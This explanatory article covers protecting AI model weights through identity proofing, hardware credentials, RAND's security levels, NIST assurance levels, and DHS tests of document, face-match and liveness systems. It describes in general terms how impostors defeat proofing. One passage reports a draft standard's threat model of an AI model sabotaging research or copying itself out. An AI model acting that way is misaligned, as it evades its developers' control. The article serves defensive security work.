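# Identity proofing and hardware credentials for access to AI model weights

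## Access to model weights and what a credential must prove

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use and alter the model without the developer. To limit access to certain people, a developer therefore has to check each person's identity (*identity proofing*), give them a credential that is hard to copy, and decide what it gives access to. In stricter arrangements, the credential is a *hardware authenticator*, a device such as a security key or smart card that holds a private cryptographic key and signs login challenges without releasing the key.

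Most of these methods come from government, banking and ordinary corporate security. What is peculiar to weights is the price of a mistake.

### What a copy of the weights gives away

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. It concentrates on weights because that one file holds the result of all the spending on training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). These prices are from 2024, but the argument depends only on the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

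A developer cannot recall stolen weights or disable them on someone else's hardware, and the thief can make unlimited copies. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible because the later report distinguishes leakage from theft. Neither finding is strong evidence of how often theft happens. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

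When customers send text to a model and receive text back through a web page or programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted, in discussing openly published weights, that the capacity to monitor use and misuse shrinks when people run a model on their own machines. The same applies to stolen weights. Safeguards do not help much either. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of them are in the weights themselves or in layers closely tied to them, so they are stolen along with the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes stolen weights as immediate, deployable capability, meaning that the thief can run the model or train it further for his own ends without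 doing any research himself.

A developer that admits the wrong API customer can limit the damage by closing the account, but if it gives the wrong person read access to the weights, revoking that access may come too late, because one successful copy is enough. API access also carries some risk of copying. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction and distillation, which reproduce all or part of a model from its answers, though most of the experts RAND consulted agreed only that the feasibility of such attacks was very uncertain. Still, most work with a model does not require anyone to read the full file, so a developer can realistically keep the group with access small.

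### Four links from a person to the weights

Suppose a developer hires an engineer who will work on the weights directly. Before she can open them, four separate connections have to hold.

1. Proofing joins the person to an identity record. The issuer, meaning the organisation that checks her identity and registers her credential, establishes that she is the real person she claims to be. If this link fails, an impostor receives a genuine credential in somebody else's name.
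2. Binding joins the record to a device: the issuer registers one particular authenticator to her account. A failure here attaches an attacker's device to an honest employee's account.
3. Authentication joins the device to a session, the stretch of time during which a server accepts commands as hers. When it fails, an attacker gets a session in her name without having her device.
4. Authorisation joins the session to the weights, through rules about what that session may do. If the rules are too loose, whoever is in the session reaches weights that her job never required.

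A strong credential does not make up for weak identity proofing. If the issuer gives an unforgeable key to an impostor, every later check will wrongly identify him as the person named in the record.

The chain leads back to a *holder*, the proofed person to whom the authenticator is registered. The *user* is the person or software operating the credential or its session at a given moment. The holder and the user are usually the same, but they differ when the holder lends a colleague her key, when a thief has both the key and its PIN, when malware on her laptop sends commands through a session she opened, or when she leaves a software agent to work in such a session. In all these cases, the log may show only the holder's name.

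Proofing is also easy to confuse with *vetting*, the judgement whether a person of known identity deserves trust. Candidate placement, one of the attacks on RAND's list, shows the difference. A capable adversary recruits and trains people before they apply, and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive posts. RAND's examples include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union. The failure was in the vetting, since Philby used his real identity and even the most careful document check would have been right to pass him.

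Vetting depends on identity proofing. A background check examines the history attached to a name, so if the applicant is using someone else's name, the investigator gets accurate information about the wrong person.

Neither check catches an employee who joins honestly and later takes a bribe or gives in to a threat, so the weights can still be leaked when all four links hold. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply "without authorization" to the acquisition or transfer, regardless of the credentials behind it. Under that definition, an insider with legitimate access who passes secrets to an outsider acts without authorisation.

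### RAND's security levels

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report, each of which matches a class of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at weights and had experts score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses, and adjusted the assignments in further rounds with the experts.

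| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
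| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| 5 | The top such institutions, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

RAND documents real cases of most of the attacks on its list, but its feasibility scores rest on expert opinion. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of that opinion rather than strict averages. It also used judgement, in consultation with the experts, to decide which set of defences would stop which class of attacker, and it does not present the resulting benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime. RAND says a system at levels 1 to 4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that someone "could plausibly" make that claim for level 5, which it considered out of reach in 2024.

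The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for credentials. Level 2 calls for hardware security keys, but its threat model excludes insiders, who RAND warns are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Background checks on all employees begin only at level 3. A developer could therefore meet the level 2 benchmark while giving hardware keys to people it has never screened.

RAND's Level 3 includes both the disgruntled researcher and the ten-person criminal crew. They have little in common as attackers, but RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. It conceded that the necessary measures overlap only in part. The grouping is useful in one respect, because measures that restrain insiders also restrain outsiders who impersonate them or take over their devices. These measures therefore help when someone other than the holder is using a credential.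 *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) focuses more on insiders. It names employees and contractors with privileged access as a threat and sets outside attackers aside unless they collude with an insider, reasoning that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one that has been publicly released.

Developers have adopted the vocabulary unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some commit to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which matches RAND's third class almost word for word, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises measures based on RAND's recommendations, including "strong authentication mechanisms", if its models prove proficient in certain dangerous areas. The reviewers gave that developer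 zero on one criterion because its thresholds for containing the model were not quantitative. The promise of strong authentication is similarly vague, since it does not commit the developer to hardware keys or to any check on who receives them.

### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not say how many experts held each view.

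The risk of a breach grows with the number of people authorised to access the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance per year of bribing, coercing, impersonating or hacking any one authorised person, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 18 per cent for 20 people, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500. Better proofing and better keys lower the 1 per cent, but they do much less to prevent bribery, and if a developer relies on them alone, the risk still rises with each person it authorises.

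Restricting access to model weights would also take tools away from some researchers. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, provide full access to the weights.

RAND addresses this by distinguishing between kinds of access. If people work through a constrained interface that lets them use the weights without reading them freely, an attacker who captures one of them gains far less, and the calculation above overstates the danger. RAND's level 3 benchmark therefore sets caps that range from 100 people for the most constrained access to 20 for the most dangerous, the ability to make copies. This seems a sensible compromise, though much of the security then depends on the interface rather than the headcount, and the exact caps rest on the same expert judgement as the rest of the framework.

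This disagreement is part of a wider one about the upper levels. Experts' opinions converged on levels 1 and 2 but diverged on the levels above. At the extremes, some experts thought the level 3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top class of attackers.

### The framework since 2024

RAND has since extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that drive AI progress. In July 2026, after a workshop with 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to these insights and distinguished *weight* security levels from *insight* security levels. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on the first scale and level 2 on the second. A credential can help guard weights because a developer can gather them in a few places behind a login. A security key can't stop someone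 from revealing an insight in conversation, and workshop participants pointed out that a valuable one may be small enough to slip out at a party.

Other work addresses the top level, level 5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for purpose-built level 5 facilities for running trained models. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier AI developers, wants those developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. According to its own page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach that level.

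Its first standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and posted that May. The draft adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and covers only the measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips. It defines "insider" more broadly than RAND's 2024 classes did, counting an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, but it leaves defences specific to that threat for later versions. For human staff, it proposes five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting at each step, and describes the scheme as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of a government security clearance. The first open question it lists is whether private vetting can be sufficient for level 5 at all, or whether governments will have to take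 part.

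## How identity proofing works

Identity proofing comes first, whoever does the vetting. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference standard. The current text, numbered SP 800-63A-4, replaced a 2017 version in July 2025. NIST wrote it mainly for US federal agencies and the companies that do identity proofing for them, but other organisations may use it voluntarily. It covers credentials for online services in general and does not mention model weights, so a developer that adopts it has to decide how much proofing to require for access to its weights.

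The standard defines three *identity assurance levels* (IALs), which are grades of confidence that an applicant is the real person she claims to be. Below IAL1, the issuer does not try to link an account to a real person. Proofing has the same three steps at every level: resolution, validation and verification.

### From a claimed name to a verified person

*Resolution* identifies the one person the applicant claims to be. The issuer collects documents and a set of core attributes. The attributes must include an identifier from government records, such as a passport or driver's licence number, which distinguishes applicants who share a name. They should also include the applicant's name, date of birth and an address. At this point the issuer does not yet know whether the applicant's claim is true.

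*Validation* tests the documents and the data. The issuer confirms that each document is genuine and accurate, and that it has not expired or is still within a period the issuer accepts. A trained agent may inspect the document by eye or touch, or software may analyse a scan. For a digital document, a computer can check the issuing authority's signature. The issuer also compares the core attributes with outside records. The best source is the body that issued the document, such as a state's motor vehicle department, or a service with direct access to that body's records. The standard also accepts regulated data companies whose information traces back to such a body, or who have cross-checked it across several sources.

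*Verification* ties the validated identity to the applicant. An agent or a computer may compare her face with the portrait on the document. She may instead show that she controls something belonging to the real person, for instance by logging in to a bank account or returning a code that the issuer sent to a confirmed address. The standard forbids verifying applicants by asking about their private history, though an issuer may still ask such questions as an extra fraud check.

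Each step guards against only some kinds of fraud. Suppose an impostor prints a false driver's licence with a real engineer's name, number and date of birth beside his own photograph. The details match outside records because they belong to the engineer, and the impostor's face matches the photograph on the licence. If the issuer relies on the licence alone, only the test of the card's authenticity can stop him, and Temoshok and colleagues allow document-scanning software to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. An issuer can reduce this risk by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph in the motor vehicle department's files. It can also ask for a document with a digitally signed chip, because changing the photograph on the chip would invalidate the signature.

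When all three steps succeed, the issuer opens an account and registers one or more authenticators to it. It must also send a notice to an address it has validated, with instructions for disputing the proofing. If an impostor has used the real engineer's identity, the notice may alert her.

### Grades of evidence

The standard grades a document by how carefully its issuer checked the recipient, how well others can test the document, and whether it helps verify the person presenting it.

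- *Fair* evidence comes from an organisation that can reasonably be expected to have followed formal procedures for confirming identity. Bank accounts, mobile phone accounts, student cards and company ID cards are examples.
- *Strong* evidence comes from an organisation with written procedures and recurring oversight by a regulator or a publicly accountable body. It also carries a portrait or another biometric. A physical driver's licence is the common case.
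- *Superior* evidence contains data that the issuing authority has signed cryptographically, and that authority must have confirmed the person's physical existence in an attended session. Examples include passports with chips, the smart cards of US federal staff, and mobile driver's licences.

The grade also depends on the equipment the issuer uses to examine the document. If the issuer cannot check the signature on a passport's chip, the passport counts as strong evidence at most, and only if the issuer can validate it another way.

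Every grade depends on an earlier proofing by somebody else. An applicant who deceived a passport office holds a genuine passport with a valid signature and his own photo, so he will pass all three steps. The public oversight requirement makes such passports rarer, but a developer cannot repeat the passport office's work.

### Four settings

The standard distinguishes four settings for proofing, according to where it takes place and whether an agent of the issuer attends.

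In *remote unattended* proofing, the applicant uses her own phone or computer and the process is fully automatic. *Remote attended* proofing adds a trained agent on live video. The applicant has to stay in view throughout, and the agent makes unpredictable requests, such as asking her to pass an object between the camera and her face, because manipulated video may fail to render these actions properly. In *on-site unattended* proofing, she uses a kiosk that the issuer controls, protects against tampering and inspects periodically. In *on-site attended* proofing, an agent supervises her at a location the issuer controls.

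Control of the equipment probably matters more than the agent's physical presence. In remote proofing, the applicant owns the camera, so an attacker may be able to feed forged images into the system behind it. Temoshok and colleagues regard every remote type as vulnerable to this in some way. On site, the camera and scanner belong to the issuer. A session can count as on-site attended even if the agent joins by video, provided that the applicant uses the issuer's kiosk and the agent watches live while the issuer collects and checks the evidence.

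A proofing agent may notice that an applicant seems frightened or that someone is coaching her. But agents can also take bribes, so the standard requires issuers to have controls against collusion by their own staff. A developer that expects well-funded attackers has to treat its proofing agents as potential targets for bribery.

### What each level requires

NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, the web edition of the chapter on levels, contains the final rules.

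| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and attendance | Any of the four settings, with or without an agent | Any of the four settings, with or without an agent | On-site attended only, with the agent in the room or on video through the issuer's kiosk |
| Evidence | One piece of any grade; fair evidence must carry a portrait or other biometric, or allow digital validation | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
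| Evidence whose ownership the issuer verifies | One piece | Every piece, or only the strongest if proofing is on-site attended | The strongest piece |
| Verification methods | Returned code, small payment, login to a related account, or face comparison by an agent or software | Depending on the evidence: returned code, small payment, login, digital wallet or smart card, comparison by an agent, or automated biometric comparison | Comparison of the applicant's face or another biometric with the evidence or the authority's records |
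| Biometric collection | Optional | Optional | The issuer must collect a sample and keep it |

IAL2 and IAL3 require the same documents. IAL3 also requires a controlled setting, a comparison of the applicant's physical features with the evidence, and a biometric sample that the issuer keeps. At IAL3, the issuer must also hand over or register the first authenticator in an attended session on site.

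An applicant can pass identity proofing at IAL2 without anyone looking at her face. She might present a driver's licence and a phone account, then return two codes, one that the issuer posted to the validated address on the licence and one that it sent to the phone. NIST considers the posted code a reasonable deterrent to high-volume fraud but concedes that relatives, close associates and criminals who have the victim's mail forwarded can intercept the letter. An attacker who wants model weights needs to succeed only once, so deterring high-volume fraud does little to protect a developer.

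Two people proofed at IAL2 may therefore have passed very different tests. An issuer that offers several verification methods at this level must record which one it used and make that record available to the organisations that rely on its proofing. A developer that buys proofing from an outside company should ask for this record, and could refuse applicants whose faces were not compared with a document.

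NIST's summary table calls for verifying all evidence presented at IAL3, but the detailed requirement requires this only for the strongest piece. A cautious issuer can satisfy both by verifying everything.

According to Temoshok and colleagues, IAL1 is meant to limit automated mass enrolment, IAL2 to also protect against basic forgery and stolen documents, and IAL3 to protect against more advanced forgery and deception. The standard sets error limits for some components, such as document scanners and face comparison software, but sets no limit on the share of impostors who may get through the whole process.

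### How software compares faces

Face comparison software turns each photograph into a set of numbers and calculates a *similarity score* for the pair. The issuer chooses a threshold, and the software declares a match when the score reaches it. Two kinds of error follow. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold:

- the *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people in which *s* ≥ *t*;
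- the *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons of a person with herself in which *s* < *t*.

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. In a hypothetical test with 10,000 pairs of photographs of different people and 1,000 pairs of the same person, software with a threshold of 0.6 wrongly matches ten of the different pairs and misses two of the true ones. Its false match rate is 0.1 per cent and its false non-match rate is 0.2 per cent. At 0.7, it wrongly matches one pair and misses eight, so the rates become 0.01 and 0.8 per cent. For this reason, a single percentage cannot express accuracy, as Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist who administered the agency's face recognition tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

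For proofing, the standard permits at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. The software in the example would meet these limits at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.6. The issuer must use the same fixed threshold for everybody, and no demographic group's error rates may be more than 25 per cent worse than those of the whole population. For example, if the software wrongly rejects 0.6 per cent of all genuine applicants, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75 per cent of those in any group.

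NIST has evaluated more than 350 algorithms in its continuing test of one-to-one face comparison. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in one update of the results, an algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs missed 1.08 per cent of true matches with the false match rate fixed at one in a million. The proofing standard allows a false match rate a hundred times higher, at which the same algorithm would miss fewer true matches.

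Even a mediocre product can probably meet the standard's two limits on photographs of this kind. Pictures that applicants take at home in dim light are harder, and issuers have to test their software in conditions close to those in which they will use it.

For a developer with a few hundred staff, chance matches hardly matter. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor whose resemblance to the portrait on the document is a matter of chance, and that the software only just meets both limits. About one in ten million accepted applicants would then be an impostor. The greater danger is an impostor who chooses a victim he resembles, tries many stolen documents, or puts his own portrait on a forged one. The false match rate is a poor guide to these cases because it is measured on pairs of people who were not selected for their resemblance.

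Issuers may also compare an applicant's face with the faces of everyone they have already enrolled, to check whether the applicant has an account under another name. The standard allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 searches, and a person must review the result before the issuer rejects an applicant.

The standard sets no equivalent limit on errors by human agents, although it requires them to have a yearly assessment and training that covers twins and lookalikes. An agent's visual comparison is sufficient even at IAL3. An issuer guarding weights could reasonably require both an agent and software to accept the match.

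### Identity and trust in ordinary hiring

The US government's Federal Identity, Credential, and Access Management Sub Committee's *Security Controls Mapping of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2024) notes that NIST's identity guidelines focus on outside users, such as citizens claiming benefits, but also apply to employees and contractors who use federal systems. One of the security controls it maps, IA-12, calls for proofing the identity of users who need accounts. A private employer usually starts from the checks it already makes when hiring, which establish different things.

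| Check | What it tests about identity | What it tests about trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Work-eligibility documents | Whether the documents look genuine and seem to belong to the new employee | Nothing; they concern the right to work |
| Commercial background check | Little directly, though inconsistent records may expose a false name | Criminal record, past employment, qualifications |
| Government security clearance | Fingerprints and interviews with acquaintances can corroborate a life history | Finances, foreign ties, conduct and loyalty, on which officials reach a judgement |
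| Proofing at IAL2 or IAL3 | Whether the applicant is the person named in validated evidence | Nothing |

The work-eligibility check is the closest to proofing. A US employer must examine documents that establish a new employee's identity and right to work. A passport can do both, or the employee can combine a driver's licence with something like a Social Security card. The employer must decide whether the documents reasonably appear genuine and relate to the employee. This resembles validation and verification by eye, but the employer is not legally expected to be an expert on forgeries. It need not compare the data with official records unless it uses the government's electronic checking service. By contrast, NIST requires a comparison with outside records or a check of signed data at every level of proofing.

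Background checks are part of vetting, not identity proofing. Temoshok and colleagues exclude decisions about a person's suitability from their standard, and their ranking of identity evidence also reflects this separation. They list company ID cards as fair evidence because employers have onboarding and background screening practices, but they rank a driver's licence higher, even though its issuer doesn't assess the holder's honesty at work.

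A clearance investigation links the two most strongly, because investigators may speak to people who have known the applicant for years. But a private company cannot commission one just to protect its commercial secrets, because it needs a government sponsor and work that involves classified information. The SL5 Task Force has therefore proposed a private approximation.

A developer that combines these checks must confirm that they all refer to the same person. For example, its recruiters may order a background check based on a CV, while its security staff carry out identity proofing on the new engineer's first day. Someone then has to confirm that both files contain the same government identifier and that the engineer who arrived is the person the hiring manager interviewed.

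### One engineer, proofed twice

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example has a driver's licence and a mobile phone account. This combination of one strong and one fair piece of evidence is enough for both IAL2 and IAL3, so the engineer can go through either process with the same documents.

At IAL2, she stays at home and deals only with software. She photographs her licence, and the software examines its security features and compares the printed text with the barcode. The issuer confirms her name, date of birth and licence number with the motor vehicle department, and her phone account with her mobile operator. She then takes a live picture of herself, which the software compares with the portrait on the licence. Because the session is remote, the issuer must also verify that she owns the phone account, so it texts her a six-digit code that expires after ten minutes. After she enters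 the code, the issuer can post a security key to her validated address.

At IAL3, she visits the issuer's office with the same licence and phone. An agent feels the licence's raised lettering, examines the licence under ultraviolet light and compares her face with the portrait. The issuer confirms the same data with the same sources. The agent checks her fingertips for glue or putty, takes her fingerprints and gives her a security key before she leaves.

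For either process, the issuer's records must contain:

- the type and issuer of each piece of evidence, and the methods of validation and verification;
- the setting, and any exception the issuer made to its normal process;
- the attributes it validated, and the highest IAL she reached;
- her consents to the use of her data, and every authenticator currently registered to her account.

The differences matter if she denies, a year later, that she ever enrolled. After the remote session, the issuer can show that software matched a live picture to a licence portrait and that somebody entered a code from her phone. But it did not control the camera, and the standard does not require it to keep the picture, so it may be unable to repeat the comparison. After the on-site session, the issuer has fingerprints from a scanner it controlled, which it can compare with hers, and it can show that the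 person who gave them also received the key. It may also have the agent as a witness, but the standard does not require the record to include the agent's name, so a developer should add it.

A remote session is cheaper and faster, which matters to a public agency with millions of applicants. Under the caps on access that RAND proposed, a developer would arrange about a hundred visits at most, so the extra assurance of IAL3 seems well worth the cost. The case for IAL3 is weaker for the much larger group who use a model only through an interface.

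### Privacy costs

Proofing creates a sensitive file on each applicant, and IAL3 adds a biometric that the applicant cannot replace if someone steals it. At an AI developer, an attacker who obtained these files could also learn which people have access to the weights and where those people live, and use this to choose targets for bribery or threats. A developer therefore has a security reason, besides the legal and ethical ones, to collect little data and protect it well.

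Temoshok and colleagues require an issuer to assess privacy risks before it introduces fraud checks and again whenever a change to its service affects personal data. The issuer may process only the personal data it needs to confirm the identity, link it to the applicant, prevent fraud and support decisions about access. It must explain which data it collects and why, obtain explicit consent for biometric data, and publish how long it keeps biometric data and how it deletes it. If someone breaches its records, it must notify the people affected.

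Consent is a weak protection for employees. NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines describe it as a way of sharing risk with applicants, suitable only when they can reasonably assess and accept that risk. An engineer whose job depends on access to the weights cannot refuse to give her fingerprints without giving up the work, because IAL3 requires a biometric sample.

Deleting identity records can also hinder an investigation. After an account closes, the issuer must erase personal information according to its published retention schedule and any legal duties to keep records. A theft of weights may come to light years after an employee has left, and by then the issuer may have deleted the evidence of who received her key. A longer schedule helps an investigator but leaves more data for an attacker to steal. Under the standard, the developer chooses the schedule and must document its choice.

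### Applicants without standard documents

Some honest applicants fail identity proofing. If 500 real employees applied, face comparison software that only just met the standard would reject about five of them on the first attempt, and a document scanner that only just met its own limit would reject about 50 of their genuine documents. Others may fail because they have recently changed their name, lost their papers or moved from a country whose records the issuer cannot search.

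A passport with a chip solves much of the problem of proofing foreign engineers. It counts as superior evidence, so it is enough on its own at IAL2 and IAL3. The credential issuer can also validate the passport's data by checking the passport country's digital signature, without finding the applicant in any American database.

The standard provides two kinds of human help for people who cannot complete the normal process. A *trusted referee* works for the issuer or for the organisation that relies on it, and is trained to make judgements in unusual cases. For instance, if an engineer's licence still shows her former surname, the referee can examine her marriage certificate. The issuer must record why it used a referee, the evidence the referee saw and the referee's decision. An *applicant reference* is someone on the applicant's side who vouches for her identity or circumstances. The issuer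 must proof the reference's identity to at least the level the applicant is seeking, and record the relationship between the reference and the applicant.

An attacker could exploit either provision by supplying an accomplice as a reference or telling a referee a convincing story. The organisation that relies on the proofing may decide, after a risk assessment, not to accept references. The standard recommends referees for people who cannot otherwise meet IAL1 or IAL2, but not for IAL3. An engineer without the required documents may therefore be unable to reach IAL3, the highest level, until she obtains them.

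An issuer has to tell organisations when it has made an exception for someone. Temoshok and colleagues suggest that organisations can then limit that person's access or monitor their account more closely. If an engineer received an exception, for example, a developer could let her query the model through a restricted interface while she waits for a passport, and give her read access to the weights only after she has completed IAL3.

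## How impostors pass proofing, and how often they are caught

An adversary can obtain a genuine credential from an honest issuer in four ways.

| Failure | What the adversary does | Check that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Presents a false or altered document, often with a real person's details beside his own portrait | Document validation |
| Borrowed document | Presents a genuine document whose owner lost it, sold it or lent it | Comparison of the applicant's face with the portrait |
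| False face | Uses a mask, a photograph or a fake video in place of the real owner's face | Liveness detection, which judges whether a live person is at the camera |
| Truthful agent | Sends someone who proves her real identity but works for him | None |

An impostor has to beat only the check that can detect his method. If he presents a forged licence with his own portrait, his face will match it, so a developer with excellent face software and a mediocre document scanner is only as safe as the scanner makes it.

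### Forged documents

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs detailed public tests of remote proofing products at a facility in Maryland. The first round was called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, and the second, in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Each round tested documents, face comparison and liveness in separate tracks. The products serve banks and government agencies, and the tests do not specifically concern model weights. DHS gives the products code names, so the public can match a score to a company only if the company identifies itself, and companies with poor scores have little reason to do so.

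In the first round, 12 document systems examined 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, using several models of phone. DHS did not publish the detailed error rates, to avoid helping fraudsters. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that Arun Vemury, who directs the DHS biometrics centre, called them "quite large". DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 per cent. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that NIST built that recommendation into its guidelines. The one-in-ten limits in NIST's proofing standard therefore seem to be based on what the better products could achieve, rather than on what a defender of valuable secrets would want.

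The second round tested seven document-validation systems on genuine and fake licences from Maryland and California. DHS obtained the fakes through its investigators' laboratory, and set a minimum *threshold* and a stricter *goal* for each measure. Five systems accepted too many fakes to meet the threshold, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 per cent of fakes.

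The best product, Microblink's, accepted 0.88 per cent of fakes and rejected 3.15 per cent of genuine documents. Incode's product rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.79 per cent of fakes. These figures come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Both companies advertised their results as a success. A bank that loses customers whenever it rejects a real licence might reasonably prefer Incode's balance, while a developer guarding weights would want Microblink's.

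### Borrowed documents

When an impostor presents a genuine document, document validation should pass it, so catching the impostor depends on face comparison, the strongest part of remote proofing. The 2025 track tested products from 16 vendors with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten products met all the thresholds and five met all the goals, but three wrongly rejected more than half of the genuine matches.

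The systems did worse against impostors who resembled their victims even loosely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system's false match rate rose elevenfold when DHS compared people of similar demographics, and that only seven of the 16 systems kept it to an acceptable level. In the first round, such impostors had been ten times more successful than random ones.

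If a system falsely matches one random pair in 10,000, an elevenfold increase raises the rate to about one in 900. An attacker with one stolen passport would still be unlikely to pass, but one who could try 80 stolen documents from people in his demographic group would have about an 8 per cent chance of at least one match, if the attempts were independent.

Face comparison also has no effect when the owner of the document cooperates and turns up in person for the check.

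### False faces and injected video

An impostor can attack the camera in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the impostor shows it a false face, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a video on a screen. In an *injection attack*, the impostor feeds false images into the system behind the camera. Most public test results concern presentation attacks.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the two error rates that testers use:

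- the *attack presentation classification error rate* is the number of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, divided by the number of attacks;
- the *bona fide presentation classification error rate* is the number of genuine presentations that the system rejects as attacks, divided by the number of genuine presentations.

DHS's first liveness track involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. DHS tested six *active* systems, which require the user to do something such as blink or turn her head, and 15 *passive* ones, which analyse a picture or video without requiring any action. Two of each type stopped every attack. The median error rate on attacks with screens and printouts was 2 per cent, but one system accepted 88 per cent of them.

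In 2025 DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Three active systems and one passive system met at least the threshold for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users. Identy's active system accepted no attacks across three classes, but it rejected 6 per cent of genuine users.

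A score of zero is good evidence that a system stops the kinds of attack in the test. Even so, if it stops all of 300 attacks, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The score is weaker evidence that the system would stop a newly developed kind of mask, which the testers could not have included. State agencies are more likely to have such a mask than the ordinary fraudsters these products mainly face.

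These results also do not carry over to injection attacks. Liveness software can look for the glare of a screen or the edge of a mask, but an injected video need not contain either. European standards have begun to treat injection attacks separately. ETSI TS 119 461, which covers identity proofing for electronic trust services, requires independent tests of injection detection under a second specification, CEN/TS 18099.

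Research on detection is at an earlier stage. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses phone sensor data recorded during a selfie as extra evidence that the capture is real. Its public dataset uses stand-ins for attacks, such as time-shifted recordings, and the paper describes its results as an initial benchmark rather than a full evaluation under CEN/TS 18099. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document attacks and detection methods, finds no unified framework for evaluating defences against both threat types it covers.

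A developer that relies on remote proofing should ask the vendor for an independent report on injection attacks. Without one, the developer should treat the system's error rate against injected video as unknown, even if the product did well against masks and photographs.

### Honest applicants whom the software rejects

The same products often reject genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, measured how lighting and the method of taking the picture affect how often this happens. They tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three models of phone in September 2024. Vendors had set their systems to reject 1 per cent of genuine users. The experiment included no attacks, so it measured only wrongful rejections.

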